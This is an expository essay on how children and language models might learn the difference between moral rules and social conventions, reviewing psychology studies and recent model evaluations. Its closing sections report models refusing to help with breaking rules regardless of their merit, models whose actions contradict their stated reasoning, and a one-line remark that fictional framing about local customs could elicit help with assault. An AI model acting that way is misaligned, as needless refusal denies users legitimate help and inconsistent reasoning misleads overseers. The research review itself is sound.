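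Royzman, Leeman and Baron answered Nichols in 2009, objecting mainly that he had never asked his participants whether the spitting affected anybody. When they repeated the experiment and asked, 71% of participants said that Bill's spitting had a negative effect on the other guests. Those who thought so were also more likely to say that it would be wrong even with the host's permission. Most participants therefore did not see the spitting as harmless, and they may have condemned it for the same kind of reason they would condemn a push.

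Royzman, Leeman and Baron's second experiment is evidence against the idea that disgusted people look for a victim to justify their reaction. They worried that the story about Bill had influenced the answers to Nichols's disgust questionnaire, so they gave participants the questionnaire two weeks before the story. This time, easily disgusted participants were no more likely than others to say that the act would be wrong without a norm against it, or in a country where people accept it. Only the participants' ratings of harm predicted those answers.

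Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman later tried to settle the matter by pitting disgust against sympathy. They wrote dilemmas in which a brother could save his twin sister from paralysis or execution only by committing incest with her. If the strength of a feeling determines how much weight a moral rule carries, then easily disgusted people should tell him to refuse, and people who feel a lot of sympathy should tell him to save her. Across three studies, how participants compared the downsides of each choice predicted their answers better than either emotion did.

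This is good evidence that adults don't resolve hard cases by adding up their feelings, but weaker evidence about learning. A girl could first notice the rule against hitting because crying upsets her, and still weigh harms calmly as an adult. The experimenters didn't change how people felt and then check whether they treated a new rule differently, which would test Nichols's idea more directly.

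### A built-in prohibition

Royzman, Leeman and Baron agreed with Turiel that harm is what sets moral rules apart, but not that children work this out for themselves. They suggested that humans may have evolved with a built-in prohibition on harming others, similar to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being even if a human orders it to. On this view, a child still learns most particular rules from other people. But unlike a rule about pajamas, a rule about how her acts affect others automatically gets a special status from this prohibition when she learns it, so she treats it as binding whatever an authority says.

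The philosopher Susan Dwyer had proposed a broader version in 1999. She compared moral learning to language learning. In Noam Chomsky's theory, children can learn to speak so quickly because they are born with the outlines of grammar. Dwyer argued that children everywhere distinguish moral rules from conventions very early because they have "something akin to a Universal Moral Grammar".

A built-in prohibition would fill the largest gap in Turiel's account, since the girl by the swing would no longer have to get from "it would be better if he were not hurt" to "people ought not to hit" by herself. The age at which children pass the task also fits this idea, as does research in Nigeria, Korea and elsewhere that Royzman and colleagues cite, in which people gave special weight to inherently harmful acts.

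Early and widespread abilities need not be innate, though. Children everywhere fall over, get hit and see other children cry well before they are four, so what they learn from these experiences can be universal too. Jesse Prinz, Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon are among the philosophers who have replied to the nativists in detail. Nativists answer that learning from experience alone is possible but unlikely, given how much children come to know. For example, children come to accept excuses such as self-defense and honest mistakes, which parents can hardly have explained case by case.

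Such excuses are also a problem for the simple version of the theory. Levy mentions that boxers give up their right not to be punched. If a prohibition on harm applied automatically and no human could lift it, people would see a boxing match as an assault. Instead, they let the person who might be hurt waive the rule, but a teacher or principal can't waive it for that person. Either the built-in prohibition already includes this difference, which makes it much more elaborate than Asimov's law, or children have to learn it.

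If the nativists are right, scenes of children hurting each other would teach the distinction only to a learner that already had something like a prohibition against harm. A language model has no evolutionary history to supply one, but it is pretrained on human writing in which people repeatedly condemn harm, so developers who fine-tune it on new scenes aren't starting from nothing.

### Inferring a rule from a few examples

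The fourth account is that children infer rules statistically, with the same general ability they use to learn other things. Nichols, who had earlier worked on emotion, developed it with Kumar and other colleagues. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses a principle from research on how people learn words. Someone who hears a new word applied to three different Dalmatians will usually take it to mean "Dalmatian", because if it meant "dog", it would be a strange coincidence that all three were Dalmatians.

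The size principle puts a number on the coincidence. Let *h* be a possible rule, |*h*| the number of acts that the rule covers and *n* the number of examples the learner has seen. If each example is a random pick from the acts the rule covers, the probability of seeing those particular examples is

P(data | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)^*n*

as long as the rule covers all of them, and zero if it doesn't. Suppose that a child is considering a narrow rule that covers 10 acts and a broad rule that covers those 10 and 30 others. Each example she sees fits both.

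| Examples seen | Probability under the narrow rule | Probability under the broad rule | Ratio in favor of the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 1/40 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 1/100 | 1/1,600 | 16 to 1 |
| 3 | 1/1,000 | 1/64,000 | 64 to 1 |

The broad rule covers four times as many acts, so three examples favor the narrow one by 4³, or 64 to 1. The child combines this ratio with what she already believed. If she had thought the broad rule ten times as likely, she should now prefer the narrow one by 6.4 to 1. A single example from the 30 other acts would eliminate the narrow rule, because it doesn't cover them.

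All of this depends on the examples being picked from the acts the rule covers. If the child instead hears a verdict on whatever happens to come up, both rules predict those verdicts equally well, and she learns nothing about which is right. Actual scolding probably falls between these two cases, since adults comment on breaches, but children commit some breaches far more often than others.

The size principle can explain much about a rule's scope, meaning which acts and people it covers. Many rules forbid doing a thing but not letting it happen. A child who learns that she mustn't drop litter doesn't usually conclude that she must pick up everyone else's. A rule against dropping litter can be broken in fewer ways than a rule against dropping it or leaving it on the ground. If everyone she has seen scolded had dropped something, the size principle favors the narrower rule, so she can learn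 it without an inborn sense of the difference between doing and allowing.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, describe an earlier finding that participants needed only one example of someone intentionally causing an outcome to infer that a rule forbade causing it but not allowing it to happen. They suggest that people expect a new rule to be of this kind because they have noticed that most rules they know are, though the bias could also be innate. In *Rational rules*, Nichols extends this approach to several other features of moral systems, including the belief that people may do anything that isn't forbidden.

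The same reasoning applies to who has to follow a rule. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir present experiments and computational analyses on rules that bind only one group. A learner who reasons statistically will infer that a rule binds only one group if all the evidence fits that, even without any built-in group loyalty.

This is a plausible explanation of how people learn that a dress code applies only to the pupils of one school, but it fits the rule against pushing less well. Suppose a learner distinguishes 40 situations in which one child might push another, and a teacher has forbidden pushing in 10 of them. "Pushing is wrong where a teacher forbids it" covers those 10 situations, and "pushing is wrong" covers all 40. If the learner sees three examples on ordinary school days, all three come from the 10, so by the arithmetic above it should prefer the narrower rule by 64 to 1. Ordinary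 examples of a moral rule alone would therefore lead a statistical learner toward convention-bound generalization, unless it started with a strong belief in the broader rule or saw somebody condemn a push that the teacher had allowed.

The size principle also can't separate two rules that cover the same acts for different reasons. One learner may think that pushing is wrong everywhere because it hurts, and another that it is wrong everywhere because every school forbids it. Both rules have the same size, so the ratio is still 1 to 1 after a hundred examples. The two learners would disagree only if a school dropped its rule. Authority independence depends on the reason for a rule, so comparing how many acts each rule covers can't establish it.

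Statistical learners could learn the distinction from other evidence. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, argue that agreement among people is evidence about whether a moral claim is true for everyone or only relative to a group, and report experiments in which participants used it that way. This inference is reasonable when people with very different customs all condemn the same act, because no single custom is likely to explain their agreement. But people can also agree on a convention, and agreement doesn't show what makes an act wrong. A learner that relied only on majority opinion would have no reason to keep condemning pushing once the majority accepted it.

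These accounts are easier to combine than the disputes over them suggest. Statistical inference is a good way to learn how far a rule extends. Turiel's comparison and the built-in prohibition are both meant to explain why some rules still hold when someone gives permission to break them, and emotion might first draw a child's attention to the victim. If emotion were essential, though, a learner without it should fail the moral/conventional task.

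### Passing the task without ordinary emotion

Psychopaths have been the main test case. They usually reason normally and know the rules, but they show little empathy or remorse. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten others, all imprisoned for murder or manslaughter. The non-psychopaths answered much like ordinary adults. The psychopaths responded to moral and conventional breaches in the same way, and almost never mentioned harm to the victim as a reason. Blair took this as a sign that people need to respond emotionally to others' distress to see how moral rules differ from conventions.

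Levy explains that the psychopaths tended to call every breach unacceptable, even a breach of convention, no matter who allowed it. This was unexpected, because if they saw the rule against hitting as just another convention, they should have said that hitting was fine with permission. Blair suspected that they wanted to look reformed and improve their chances of release. Other philosophers have pointed out that the answers could equally mean that psychopaths consider every rule a moral one. In either case, it is hard to base a theory of moral learning on the answers of ten men who may have been trying to look reformed.

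Later research gave mixed results. Blair reported in 1997 that children with psychopathic tendencies resembled the adult psychopaths. But according to Royzman and colleagues, he found in another study that such children distinguished moral from conventional breaches on all the usual measures and mentioned harm about as often as other children did. Royzman and colleagues also cite Dolan and Fullam (2010), who found no significant link between the emotional side of psychopathy and performance on the task among juvenile offenders.

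The largest challenge to Blair's result came from *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy. To remove the incentive to condemn everything, they told participants that half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to identify those acts. The offenders' total psychopathy score did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

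Levy thinks this conclusion is too quick, because the new format changed the question. Blair had asked offenders what they thought, whereas Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked them to predict what most people would think, and also told them how many acts belonged in each group. An anthropologist can say what a community considers wrong without agreeing with any of it, and a clever psychopath could do the same. Levy reports that intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in scores, and that offenders with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy did somewhat worse. Both findings fit the idea that the offenders had learned how other people classify acts. He predicts that psychopaths with nothing to gain from looking good would deny that some of these rules bind them.

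His objection applies more strongly to a language model, which may sort acts correctly only because it has learned to predict how people usually sort them. Asking the model for its "own" opinion would solve this problem less easily than it might with a prisoner, because people have often written answers of that kind too.

Some later evidence suggests that the emotional deficit does matter when the harm is itself emotional. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything. The study found an effect of psychopathy in samples of the general public when it separated judgments about causing distress from judgments about physical injury. In 2013, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed research using the moral/conventional task and five other methods, and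 concluded that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgment seem subtle, much more so than their behavior would suggest.

Researchers often discuss autism alongside psychopathy, but studies of autism test something different. Autistic people usually respond to other people's emotions but may have difficulty working out what others believe or intend. Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, review several studies in which autistic participants distinguished moral from conventional breaches. The participants also distinguished a distressed victim from someone who was upset but had not been wronged, so they weren't simply condemning any action followed by distress.

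Autistic people gave less developed reasons than non-autistic people, and they did not rate moral breaches as more serious than disgusting acts like drinking tomato soup from the bowl at a dinner party. School-aged autistic children, unlike non-autistic children, also judged a wrong act more harshly if the victim cried. Margoni and Surian conclude that autistic people get the simple cases right by relying on outcomes and on the victim's visible emotion.

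That method fails when an act's outcome doesn't match its intention. A child who throws a stone at another child and misses makes nobody cry, but one who trips and knocks a friend over may make the friend cry. In one study, autistic adults failed to distinguish accidental harm from a failed attempt to harm, and judged the accident more harshly than other participants did. A model could learn the same shortcut of judging acts by their outcomes if every wrong in its training scenes ended in tears and every accident ended harmlessly. It would still pass the moral/conventional task as long as the task's stories were about deliberate shoves.

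## Whether there is one distinction to teach

The moral/conventional task normally uses simple, deliberate wrongs like shoving. When researchers ask about military discipline, funeral customs or a dead pet, people's answers fit the two categories less neatly. The task asks whether an authority could permit the act, whether it would be wrong in other places, and why it is wrong. If the answers to these questions reliably go together, a model that learned one might also learn the others. Otherwise, a developer has to decide which to train for, and test each one.

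The philosopher Victor Kumar, developing a suggestion by Kelly and colleagues, has defended the view that these features go together. He compares moral judgment to gold. Chemists started with samples that everybody called gold, looked for properties that the samples shared and other metals lacked, and so worked out what gold is. Turiel and his colleagues arguably did the same with moral judgment. They started with obvious cases such as hitting and found a pattern in people's answers that was missing when they asked about obvious breaches of convention. If something in human psychology ties these features together, they show what a moral judgment is, and philosophers would call moral judgment a natural kind.

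The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 1993 study in which Orthodox Jewish children thought that no authority could change certain religious rules, but did not extend those rules to everyone. Kumar answers that a natural kind of this sort can have exceptions, because its features only have to go together most of the time. The dispute is therefore about how common the exceptions are.

### Bhubaneswar and Chicago

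Richard Shweder, a cultural psychologist, suspected that they were common outside the West. For *Culture and moral development*, Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller (1987) questioned adults and children aged five to thirteen from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in Orissa, and from Christian and Jewish families in Hyde Park, Chicago. In one of their 39 stories, a man kicks a dog sleeping on the road. In another, a son has his hair cut and eats chicken the day after his father's death, and in a third, a widow eats fish two or three times a week.

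Both groups treated kicking the dog as a moral breach. The Americans saw nothing wrong with the chicken or the fish, but the Indians considered both serious wrongs and gave answers that marked them as moral. Hardly any of the breaches counted as conventional in Bhubaneswar, and Shweder and colleagues concluded that people there made little or no use of the idea of a convention.

Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied that the Indians and the Americans weren't judging the same acts. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish was a "hot" food that would arouse the widow. She might then have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and lead to great suffering. Given these beliefs, eating fish would harm someone, just as the son's eating chicken was believed to endanger his father's soul. Turiel and colleagues also noticed that even the Americans had judged acts to be conventional far less often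 than usual, so Shweder's questions may have been bad at detecting conventions anywhere.

The reply keeps harm at the center of morality by treating the disagreement as one about facts rather than values. It also shows how little we can conclude from the principle without the facts. A model that fully understood why harm matters could condemn the widow or defend her, depending on whether it assumed that her husband's spirit could suffer.

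### Taboos without a victim

*Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) used stories about private acts that offend people but hurt nobody, in order to rule out hidden victims. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with it. A family cooks and eats its dog after a car kills it. In the best-known story, a man buys a dead chicken every week, has sex with it, then cooks and eats it.

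The researchers interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the wealthy south and Recife in the poor northeast. Half were children aged 10 to 12 and half were adults aged 19 to 26. In each city, half the participants came from a richer group and half from a poorer one. The richer adults were all university students. After every story, the interviewer asked whether anyone was hurt. Adults named a victim other than the person acting in only 13% of cases.

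The interviewer also described two countries, one where people often do the act and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were OK. Anyone who said one custom was wrong counted as judging the act wrong everywhere.

| Adults who judged the act wrong everywhere | Pushing a child off a swing | Five taboo stories, average | Taboo stories, only where the person found the act harmless but bothersome |
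|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 83% | 70% | 76% |
| Recife, students | 50% | 26% | 33% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 87% | 64% | 79% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 60% | 29% | 28% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 87% | 63% | 60% |
| Philadelphia, students | 67% | 14% | 10% |

Among adults, social class made much more difference than country. Race doesn't explain this, because everyone interviewed in Porto Alegre was white and the class gap there was still large. Half the students in Recife would not condemn another country's custom of pushing children off swings, so even answers about the textbook case depend on how the interviewer words the question.

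In the student groups and among the richer Philadelphia children, judging an act wrong everywhere correlated more strongly with seeing harm in it than with being bothered by it. In most of the other groups, it correlated more strongly with being bothered, as Nichols's theory of emotion would suggest. The poorer children in Recife barely distinguished between the stories. All of them judged the push wrong everywhere, and 87% said the same about going to school without the required uniform, even though the interviewer had first practised with them the idea that countries can have different customs.

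Haidt and colleagues also asked whether the person should be "stopped or punished in any way", and took a yes as a sign of a moral judgment. Social domain theorists object that schools punish breaches of convention too. The results support this objection, since 60% of the adults wanted someone to stop or punish the boy without a uniform, but only 17% judged his act wrong everywhere. The objection doesn't undermine the finding of a class gap, because answers to the question about the two countries show that gap on their own. The study has a bigger weakness, which is that nobody asked whether an authority could make the acts all right.

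Turiel had already found a similar case in a 1991 study with Hildebrandt and Wainryb, in which a substantial number of American high school and college students judged incest wrong in other countries and regardless of the law. They seldom mentioned harm, justice or rights, and instead appealed to custom or to what is psychologically, biologically or religiously normal. Turiel and colleagues did not call these judgments moral because they reserved the word for clear cases of harm and unfairness. That choice of term doesn't change the finding that these students treated an act as wrong regardless of authority without giving harm as the reason.

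Later studies filled the gap about authority. Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016), in *Are there different moral domains?*, gave short stories to 266 university students in Ulan Bator, Mongolia. Students who called an act wrong had to say whether it would still be wrong if an authority they trusted said it wasn't, and whether it would still be wrong if the person who did it lived in a country where everyone accepted it.

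Of the 41 students who thought it wrong to punch a stranger for fun, 34 said yes to both questions. So did 29 of the 35 who condemned a man with a stomachache for relieving himself in an empty Buddhist temple, and 18 of the 27 who thought it wrong for a schoolgirl to eat noodles with her hands. The students said yes to both questions less often about breaches of etiquette than about harm and cheating, so they made some distinction.

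Berniūnas and colleagues then asked whether the act had hurt anyone or been unfair. Most students who held firm about the temple saw harm, unfairness or both. But of the 17 who held firm about the noodles and answered these questions, 13 saw neither. These are small groups from one city, though *Moralization East and West*, which used the same two criteria, also found Chinese participants slightly more inclined than Americans and Lithuanians to moralize several kinds of breach. Evidently, some people give the moral pattern of answers for an act they consider harmless. Human verdicts collected from many places would include such judgments, so a model trained on them couldn't infer from a firm verdict that there was a victim.

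### Harms that permission seems to excuse

The opposite exception would be an act that clearly hurts someone but people excuse when an authority allows it. Kelly and colleagues looked for such acts in an online survey of 1,635 adults. Each participant read one scenario, said whether the act was OK and rated it from 0 to 9, then did the same for a version with one detail changed. In one scenario, a sergeant who trains elite commandos threatens and beats them during mock interrogations, leaving injuries that can last a week or more. His superiors have forbidden this in one version and said it is acceptable in the other.

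| Act | Said it was OK if nobody had forbidden it | Said it was OK if forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Hair-pulling | 14% | 4% |

Distance in time also mattered. Many participants thought it was acceptable for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago, but not in 2004. The difference was much smaller for slavery, which 11% called OK in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% called OK in the American South.

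The order of the two versions affected the answers in all but three scenarios, a complication that Kelly and colleagues weren't sure how to interpret. Paulo Sousa and Jared Piazza raised a more important objection, arguing that many participants had considered these harms justified. Someone may think that rough training saves soldiers' lives and object to the sergeant only because he disobeyed orders, and would then have no objection if there were no such orders. Sousa and colleagues therefore propose that people treat a harm as a moral breach only if they think it unjust. For example, it isn't wrong for a dentist to hurt a patient to repair a tooth, but it is wrong to cause the same pain to steal a gold tooth.

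In 2015 Daniel Fessler, who had worked on the online survey, and a large team published a study that used acts much harder to justify, including rape and a man beating his wife without provocation. They interviewed people in seven societies, among them the Tsimane of Bolivia, villagers on Yasawa in Fiji, and Californians. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", then rated it again supposing that a local authority approved of it, or that it had happened long ago or far away. Condemnation tended to weaken in every society. Fessler and colleagues call this moral parochialism. They think moral judgment evolved mainly to help people manage their standing among their neighbors, so people are less troubled by wrongs that are distant or that local leaders accept.

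Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, reanalysed the data to count how many verdicts had reversed. Among people who had first called an act bad or extremely bad, 86% to 98% of responses, depending on the society, still rated it that way after the authority approved it. The range was 77% to 97% for acts long ago and 83% to 98% for acts far away. Even when Piazza and Sousa counted a step from "extremely bad" to "bad" as a change, most responses in every society were no less severe than before.

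Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, answered that their theory had predicted only that people would condemn distant wrongs less, not that they would come to approve of them. Among people who changed their ratings, more than four times as many became more lenient as became harsher after an authority approved the act, and more than eleven times as many did when the act was far away. The scale probably exaggerates these ratios, because anyone who started at "extremely bad" could not become harsher. But when Fessler and colleagues reduced the answers to wrong or not wrong, as Piazza and Sousa preferred, the effect remained in the combined data and disappeared in only one of the seven societies.

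The two sides largely measure different things. Authority independence concerns whether people still judge an act wrong after an authority approves it, and for unjust harms they did in roughly nine out of ten responses. How strongly they condemn the act is less stable. A model that still refuses to call a beating acceptable, but describes it more mildly once a chief has approved it, would resemble many of the people in Fessler's study.

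Piazza and Sousa suggest that the few who reversed their verdicts may have assumed that the authority knew something they didn't, such as a reason for the blow. Permission can be evidence in this way. If a surgeon approves a painful operation, a sensible observer should infer that it probably helps the patient. That differs from thinking that the surgeon's approval would make a useless operation all right. A learner needs to be able to learn from what an authority knows without treating the authority's word as what makes the act right or wrong.

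### Seriousness and second thoughts

Some of the standard result could also come from differences in seriousness. In an unpublished study by Fitton and Dowker, children stopped distinguishing the two kinds of breach when both seemed equally serious, and even tended to judge the conventional behavior more obligatory. The philosopher David Shoemaker cites this result against Blair's prison study, which included seriousness among its measures. Smetana and colleagues reply that ratings of badness are less informative than the criterion judgments, because every broken rule is by definition wrong and punishable. This reasonably defends the criterion questions in general, but it doesn't explain Fitton and Dowker's result, because the children also stopped distinguishing the breaches when asked whether the wrong depended on a rule.

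Training data could easily create the same confusion. If every moral breach in a set of stories is serious and every conventional one is trivial, a model can sort them all correctly by seriousness alone. It would then misclassify a small unkindness, or a breach of protocol that scandalizes a royal court.

Another explanation for untidy answers, from Royzman, Landy and Goodwin, is that some people don't think the question through. Their less reflective participants went on condemning pajamas at work after everyone had agreed to allow them. The researchers pointed out that breaking a convention can also do harm, as when bad table manners upset the other guests. But that harm depends on norms that people could agree to change, and someone who doesn't imagine the norm gone may miss this.

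They also suggested that Haidt's poorer participants condemned harmless taboos everywhere because poverty had impaired their thinking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they could have tested this by collecting data from both classes, but didn't. Haidt's figures cast doubt on this as a full explanation. Among the poorer adults in Philadelphia, 87% judged the push wrong everywhere, but only 10% said the same of the missing uniform. These adults could evidently imagine a school without a uniform rule, yet they still judged most of the taboo acts wrong everywhere.

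### Moral rules as one kind of social norm

Some theorists conclude that moral rules are simply social norms that people care about a great deal. The philosopher Joseph Heath thinks many of his colleagues seized on Turiel's work because they didn't want morality to be part of culture. If moral rules are social norms, much like etiquette, that can seem to imply that right and wrong vary from place to place. In 2006, Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people have a psychological mechanism that picks up the norms of their community and motivates them to comply and to punish those who don't. The same mechanism can handle a rule about violence and a rule about food, so it would be unsurprising that some Mongolian students were as firm about noodles as others were about punching.

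Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues apply a view of this family to AI in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They note that people behave differently with friends, with family and at the office, and that a comedy-writing assistant should likewise behave differently from a customer-service representative. Communities maintain such standards by approving of some behavior and disapproving of other behavior, and the standards change over time. This is a good description of much of what a system must learn to work in many settings. It also suits silly rules, which a newcomer usually does best to follow without demanding a reason.

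A system that took its standards only from local approval would not object when a community approved of hurting someone. It would have accepted whipping in the navies that once approved of it, and slavery in slave-owning societies. The people whose approval counted were seldom the ones being whipped. If the system were a language model, a user might get its help with a real assault just by writing a paragraph of fiction about local customs that allow it.

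All of this can be true even if Heath is right about where moral rules come from. A community can learn a rule against beating people in the same way it learns its table manners, and still have good reason not to let a local leader suspend it. But people can also mistake their own customs for rules that no leader may suspend, as the poorer children in Recife apparently did with school uniforms. That risk is a reason to protect only rules against acts with an identifiable victim, and to leave dress, food and forms of address to local practice.

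### What can be scored, and what has to be chosen

Even if moral judgment is not a natural kind, each question in the task still has a definite meaning, and a tester can score a model's answers to each one separately. A single total would be misleading, since the Orthodox Jewish children would pass the question about authority and fail the one about place. The tester also needs to score how bad the model rates the act separately from its verdict. *Moral parochialism misunderstood* gives a reason to do this, because condemnation can weaken long before it reverses.

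A further check is to change the harm and keep the rule the same. *Representations of moral violations* separates two claims that the standard task tends to conflate: that an act would be wrong even where the rules permit it, and that it intrinsically harms someone. The dentist example gives a simple test of the second claim. If a model applies the rule against hurting people for the reason behind it, its verdict should change when the dentist's purpose changes from repairing the tooth to stealing it, even if the pain and the clinic's regulations stay the same. Its verdict on the theft should not change when the clinic's director approves.

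These scores can show that a model's judgments depend on harm and unfairness, but someone must first decide what counts as either. If a user in Bhubaneswar asks whether a widow may eat fish, the designer has to decide whether an offended spirit counts as a victim, or whether the model should explain the belief and leave the decision to her. The sergeant case is different because the injuries are real and people disagree about whether better training justifies them. When nobody had forbidden the abuse, 58% of an online sample accepted it, but their view doesn't settle what a model ought to say.

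Developers also have to choose how a model should treat harmless taboos, and they may not notice that they are choosing. The Philadelphia students, who mostly saw the flag and the chicken as a person's own business, were the most permissive adults Haidt and colleagues interviewed. AI company employees are likely to have more in common with these students than with the adults whom the interviewers stopped outside a nearby McDonald's.

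## How language models judge and act on moral and conventional rules

Every trained model treats taboos, dress codes and orders in some particular way, even if its developers never chose it. Researchers can study this by asking a model to judge an act or to help someone carry it out. The two methods often give different results.

### Rating single acts

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models a survey of 116 one-sentence scenes that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. The survey draws on Haidt and colleagues' moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each moral scene shows a breach of one of these. In a care scene, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway. In an authority scene, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the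 car after her curfew. Other scenes show people who merely break a social norm, such as by using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one. The models rated each scene separately, from 0 for "not at all wrong" to 4 for "extremely wrong".

The models ranked the groups of scenes in roughly the same order as the Americans did. On average, they were harsher than the Americans about breaches of care, fairness and liberty, and milder about breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity. Most models gave the social-norm scenes an average score of about zero. Only xAI's Grok models and Meta's Llama models rated these scenes at least as severely as the Americans did.

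A score near zero for the rotary phone is reasonable, but it is weak evidence of how a model treats conventions, because nobody forbids rotary phones. A model that also gave a zero to wearing pajamas at a school that bans them would be ignoring a rule in force. The higher scores from Grok and Llama suggest that they treat unusual behavior as slightly wrong, as some of the Americans evidently did.

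The sanctity scenes include a man who has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner, nearly the same story Haidt told in Philadelphia and Brazil. The models rated such scenes less severely than the average American did, which puts them closer to Haidt's Philadelphia students than to the other adults he interviewed. Larger and more capable models were even further from the American average in the same direction. Kirgis found that models from the same company resembled each other. The companies' fine-tuning could have caused the differences, but the survey can't show at what stage of training they arose. The gap between the models and the average American was widest for loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train for directly.

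All of these scores measure how bad an act seems. A model could rate hitting as much worse than wearing pajamas and still fail the question about a teacher's permission, as the four-year-olds in the study by Yucel and colleagues did. A survey like this one would not reveal that failure.

Moral rules and social conventions can be labeled separately, but many everyday situations involve both. Social Chemistry 101, a dataset that Maxwell Forbes and colleagues released in 2020, contains short rules of thumb about everyday situations, with separate labels for rules about morality and rules about social norms. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) had 871 people judge 450 situations from the dataset, with at least three people judging each. The raters found 78% of the situations socially inappropriate and 73% morally wrong, so at least half must have been both. If a model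 condemns one of those, nobody can tell which kind of rule it is applying.

Rai and colleagues mainly studied how models expect other people to react when someone breaks a rule. Human raters expected family and close friends to do nothing in 22% of cases, and strangers to do nothing in 60%. The six models predicted more gossip and confrontation than people did, and when asked what observers ought to do, they favored confrontation even more. They expected the offender's family and friends to feel shame or guilt in 4% to 11% of their answers, compared with about 19% of human answers. A developer who used such models to write training scenes might therefore get bystanders who punish more and sympathize less than real people do.

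### Condemning an act and then helping with it

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested how OpenAI models judge and act, using stories about taboo acts that offend people but harm nobody. In the first part, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 judged the acts much as people do, though they condemned them a little less and were less inclined to say anyone should step in. The models also rated how harmful each act was and how much it bothered them. Only the ratings of bother predicted which acts they condemned.

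In this respect the models, though lenient, differed from Haidt's students, whose verdicts mostly followed harm. The models probably learned this pattern from their training text, in which people call such acts both disgusting and wrong. The stories may also have made harm look less important than it is. Because their writers deliberately removed the victims, the ratings of harm probably varied too little to predict much.

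In the second part, the researchers used GPT-5 as an agent that could take on tasks for a user as well as answer questions. GPT-5 consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped when a user directly asked it to make one possible. It always refused a control request in which the user stated a malicious intention.

The study treats this as a failure because the model's moral verdicts did not restrain its actions. A more charitable explanation is that GPT-5 was acting on a rule against hurting others, which would lead it to help with the harmless acts and refuse the malicious one. In that case, its conduct was more principled than its verdicts. Many people would similarly be appalled by a neighbor who ate a dead pet but wouldn't try to stop them, because it is the neighbor's own business. The control request can't show whether this explanation is right, because it differed from the others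 both in the harm it would do and in the user's open malice. A better control would be a harmful request from a user who sounds friendly.

Models' actions can also conflict with the reasons they give. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic moral dilemmas and had other language models sort them into Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Nearly all the answers fell into the two highest stages, where people appeal to principles of justice. Most adults argue from law and social order, one level down. Small models reached the two highest stages as easily as large ones. Some models then chose actions that contradicted their own arguments.

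Kohlberg's stages are a poor tool for separating morality from convention, for the reasons Turiel and Nucci gave. But Kasat's finding still shows that a language model can easily produce a high-minded justification. A tester who considered only a model's reasons, and not its answers about rules and permission, would be assessing how well the model writes.

Before most of this research, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-4's explanations of moral and conventional breaches in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. University students and GPT-4 each explained why ten acts were or weren't wrong. Five were moral breaches, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five were conventional ones, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers picked the best student explanation of each act, and 286 American adults compared it with GPT-4's without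 knowing that a computer had written one of them. The adults generally preferred GPT-4's explanations and considered their author more intelligent, fair and trustworthy. Their preference was stronger for the moral breaches than for the conventional ones.

This experiment measured people's opinion of GPT-4's explanations, not whether GPT-4 could tell moral rules from social conventions. Nobody asked the model whether the T-shirt would be fine if the family had requested casual clothes, or whether the robbery would be fine if the police had approved it.

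### Requests to break bad rules

Besides asking for help with taboo acts, users ask how to get around rules, some of which deserve little respect. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models consider the merits of a rule before they decline to help somebody break it. They built 1,290 cases in five families. In the control family, the rule is just, comes from a legitimate authority and applies fairly to the user, so a model should refuse. In the other four, something undermines the rule or the user's duty to obey it.

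| Family | Why the user may not have to obey | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate authority | The body behind the rule has no right to make it | A city council tries to regulate how online retailers ship goods between states |
| Defective content | The rule is unjust, arbitrary, pointless or out of date | A workplace bans red clothing, with no safety or branding reason |
| Unfair application | Officials enforce a sound rule selectively, retroactively or without any appeal | A city fines one street vendor for having no permit and ignores the others on the block |
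| Justified exception | The rule is sound, but this person has a compelling reason to break it | A traveler climbs through a friend's window to fetch a passport before a flight |

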